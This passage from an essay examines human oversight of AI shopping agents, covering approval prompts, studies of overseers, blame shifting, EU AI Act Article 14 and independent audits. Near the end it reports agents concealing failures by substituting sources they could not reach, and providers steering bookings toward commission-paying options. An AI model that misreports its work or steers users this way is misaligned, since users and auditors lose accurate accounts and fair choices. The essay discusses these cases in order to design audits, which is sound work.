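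A stronger reply is that people can set goals and limits and deal only with exceptions, without following the steps at all. A restaurant owner decides on the menu and tastes a dish that a customer sends back, but doesn't watch the cook chop onions. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, since they recommend limiting what agents may do without approval and automating checks that don't need human judgement.

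The experiments support the part of this reply about exceptions, since Anthropic's automated reviewer caught many more dangerous commands than the testers who had to approve each step. The evidence on goals is less encouraging. In Yan's study, people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Most of their rules only postponed the decision, so the result is weak evidence about firm limits, but it shows that people who can set their own limits don't automatically set good ones.

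Supervising by exception also fails when nothing triggers an exception. The $395 room meets the goal and breaks no limit, and the same is true of the best room on the three sites the agent could open. Limits also go out of date. A user who no longer knows what groceries cost can't tell whether $12 per product is still a sensible maximum. Supervising by exception therefore works well for routine errors, which software can compare with the mandate, but it doesn't address steering or hidden options.

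### When overseers doubt that they matter

People also need a reason to keep checking. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. After six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive, and seven of the eight questioned whether their feedback had any effect.

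In week 9, the researchers added five features to the interface that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' earlier feedback.

The filter made the work less monotonous, and sharing conversations created a sense of community. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery of the task higher than before, and one rated it the same. Yet in the final workshop, all eight were still concerned about whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for overseers being unable to see their interventions change the system or help the people affected.

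The tutors were largely right to doubt their influence on the assistant. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of their feedback before letting it change the assistant, so their feedback changed it only once. An interface that had convinced the tutors of their influence would have misled them, so the study doesn't show that interfaces fail to communicate real influence. It also covered only eight people, who used the new features for about three weeks.

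A shopper who removes muesli from the basket sees the effect immediately, but one who rates a substitute "bad" doesn't know whether the rating will change next week's order. The agent could show "You rejected this yoghurt on 5 November, so it's off your list", provided the software has actually removed it.

The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues point out that an interface can display a standard and show where people disagree with it, but somebody has to choose the standard. If one member of a household wants the cheapest yoghurt and another wants organic, a better review page won't resolve their disagreement.

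Several tutors valued the work because they learned from the assistant. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, since people who learn a task from the system they oversee may lose the independence they need to judge it. Someone who knows hotel prices only from the agent's shortlists has no independent way to tell that $395 is too much.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. In her account, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses accidents including Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, and argues that public accounts tended to focus on the operators' mistakes.

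Sellers' terms can make shoppers responsible for what their agents buy. Best Buy, for example, treats purchases by a digital agent as if the customer had made them, according to Realtid. Approval prompts can strengthen the seller's case, because each approval leaves a record that the user agreed. An appeals court also described Perplexity's agent as the user's tool, but it was deciding who accesses Amazon's computers, not who pays for a wrong order.

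The comparison with pilots and plant operators has limits. A shopper chooses to use the agent and benefits from the time it saves. It is fair to hold shoppers responsible if they type the wrong date, but much less fair if the agent hid a cheaper room or the provider steered the choice. Reimbursement rules cover only some of these cases.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that they relied on people to do things that, according to research, people generally can't do. He argues that such policies legitimize flawed systems, because having a person in the process makes a system seem safe enough to use. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to that person.

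Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people can't avoid, whereas a shopper who distrusts an agent can stop using it. But a provider can still release an unreliable agent and point to the user's click on "Confirm", much as an agency can point to an official's signature. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as intended. Before treating users' approval as a safeguard, a provider could likewise publish its agent's error rate and the share of planted errors that users catch.

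### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out oversight requirements for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on what is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
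- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

An ordinary shopping agent doesn't fall under this article. The high-risk category covers certain safety-related products and a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance, but not buying groceries or booking hotels. An insurer's pricing system could be high-risk even though the agent that compares the insurer's offers for a customer is not.

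The Act's duties for organizations that use high-risk systems, such as assigning oversight to trained people, don't apply to someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act separately prohibits manipulative AI in any risk category, but this prohibition requires significant harm, and overpaying $15 for a hotel room would hardly qualify.

Article 14 is still a useful checklist for designers. It can require a provider to make errors visible and to give users a stop button, but these requirements don't ensure that anyone checks for errors. Faas and colleagues cite the view that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight, even though the process can't continue without their approval.

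### How much choosing people should keep

*The End of Shopping*, a forthcoming law review article by Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, argues that even a perfectly reliable shopping agent would take something valuable from people. Bartholomew argues that people enjoy looking forward to what they have chosen, and that ordinary purchases, such as fair-trade coffee, let them express who they are and what they value. People also shop together, and a gift means less if nobody spent time thinking about the person receiving it.

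He also cites evidence that people resist losing control. In one study of travel bookings, participants who learned that their choices could be predicted deliberately picked trips that didn't match their stated preferences. This shows that some people will accept a worse trip to assert their independence, but not how they would feel about an agent they had chosen to use.

The opposing argument is that many choices, such as comparing cancellation clauses, are a burden and not a form of self-expression. The National Law Review points out that people often stay with an expensive bank or insurer because switching is difficult, and an agent could switch for them. In such cases, delegating would give people more influence over the outcome, because they would otherwise leave things as they are.

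The evidence for choice overload, the idea that too many options burden people, is mixed. In an experiment published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought a jar, compared with 3% at a display of 24. But a 2010 analysis of 50 experiments by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues found an average effect close to zero, so a large selection is a burden only in some circumstances. An agent can also reduce the number of options by offering a shortlist and leaving the final choice to the user.

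Bartholomew and Becher's concerns apply much more to some purchases than to others. Few people look forward to washing powder, but choosing a birthday present may be the point of giving it. The argument about anticipation is weaker for the hotel, since people can look forward to a weekend away no matter who booked the room. A good default would therefore vary with the purchase, and users could delegate the groceries but still choose the coffee or the gifts themselves. This gives people control over which decisions they make, but only if they can take a category back as easily as they delegated it.

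### What could replace the user's vigilance

Users can't detect steering from a single purchase, so other people have to look for it across many. According to the National Law Review, Bartholomew proposes safeguards that include independent audits, "algorithmic nutrition labels", protections against self-dealing, an off switch, and the right to take one's data elsewhere.

Requiring the provider to serve the user's interests would address the cause of steering. The provider's incentives depend on how it is paid. A percentage commission rewards it for choosing expensive rooms, and a commission that only some hotels pay rewards it for choosing those hotels. Charging the same fixed fee for every booking removes both incentives, but the provider still has an incentive to make bookings the user would be better off without, because it earns nothing when the agent doesn't book. A subscription removes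 that incentive too, but the user then pays for the agent directly.

Disclosing payments is easier to require but does less. A notice such as "we earn $12 if you book this room" discloses the conflict of interest, but not the $380 room. If it appears on every purchase, users will soon stop reading it. Disclosure may work better when software reads it. The models in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored, so clear labels can help an agent resist sellers' ads, but they don't help if the agent's provider receives the money and has trained the agent to earn it.

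Independent auditors can detect steering that individual users can't. They could offer an agent pairs of equally suitable rooms and randomly decide which room in each pair pays a commission. An unbiased agent would pick the paying room about half the time. If the agent picked it 60% of the time, auditors would need about 200 test bookings for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. A user who books four rooms a year would need 50 years to make that many, and wouldn't know which rooms paid a commission.

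Auditors can also check whether an agent reports its failures honestly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving agents tasks that can't be completed and comparing their summaries with the raw logs. For a shopping agent, the task could be to find a refundable room in a test shop that has none. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by replacing sources they couldn't reach. A user who reads only the summary would be unlikely to notice this.

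Audits also have weaknesses. A provider might recognize the test accounts and treat them better, as a carmaker can tune an engine for an emissions test. The results may become outdated when the provider changes the model or signs a new advertising deal, so auditors would have to repeat the tests. An audit also finds a pattern without correcting the individual bookings that produced it, so users who overpaid get their money back only if the provider owes them compensation.

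Users can act on a bad audit result only if they can leave the provider. Writing the grocery mandate took 15 minutes, and the agent has since learned which brands the household prefers. If the user can't take the mandate and the order history to another provider, they have to write the mandate again and the new agent has to relearn their preferences. Many people will instead put up with an agent that costs them an extra $3 a week.
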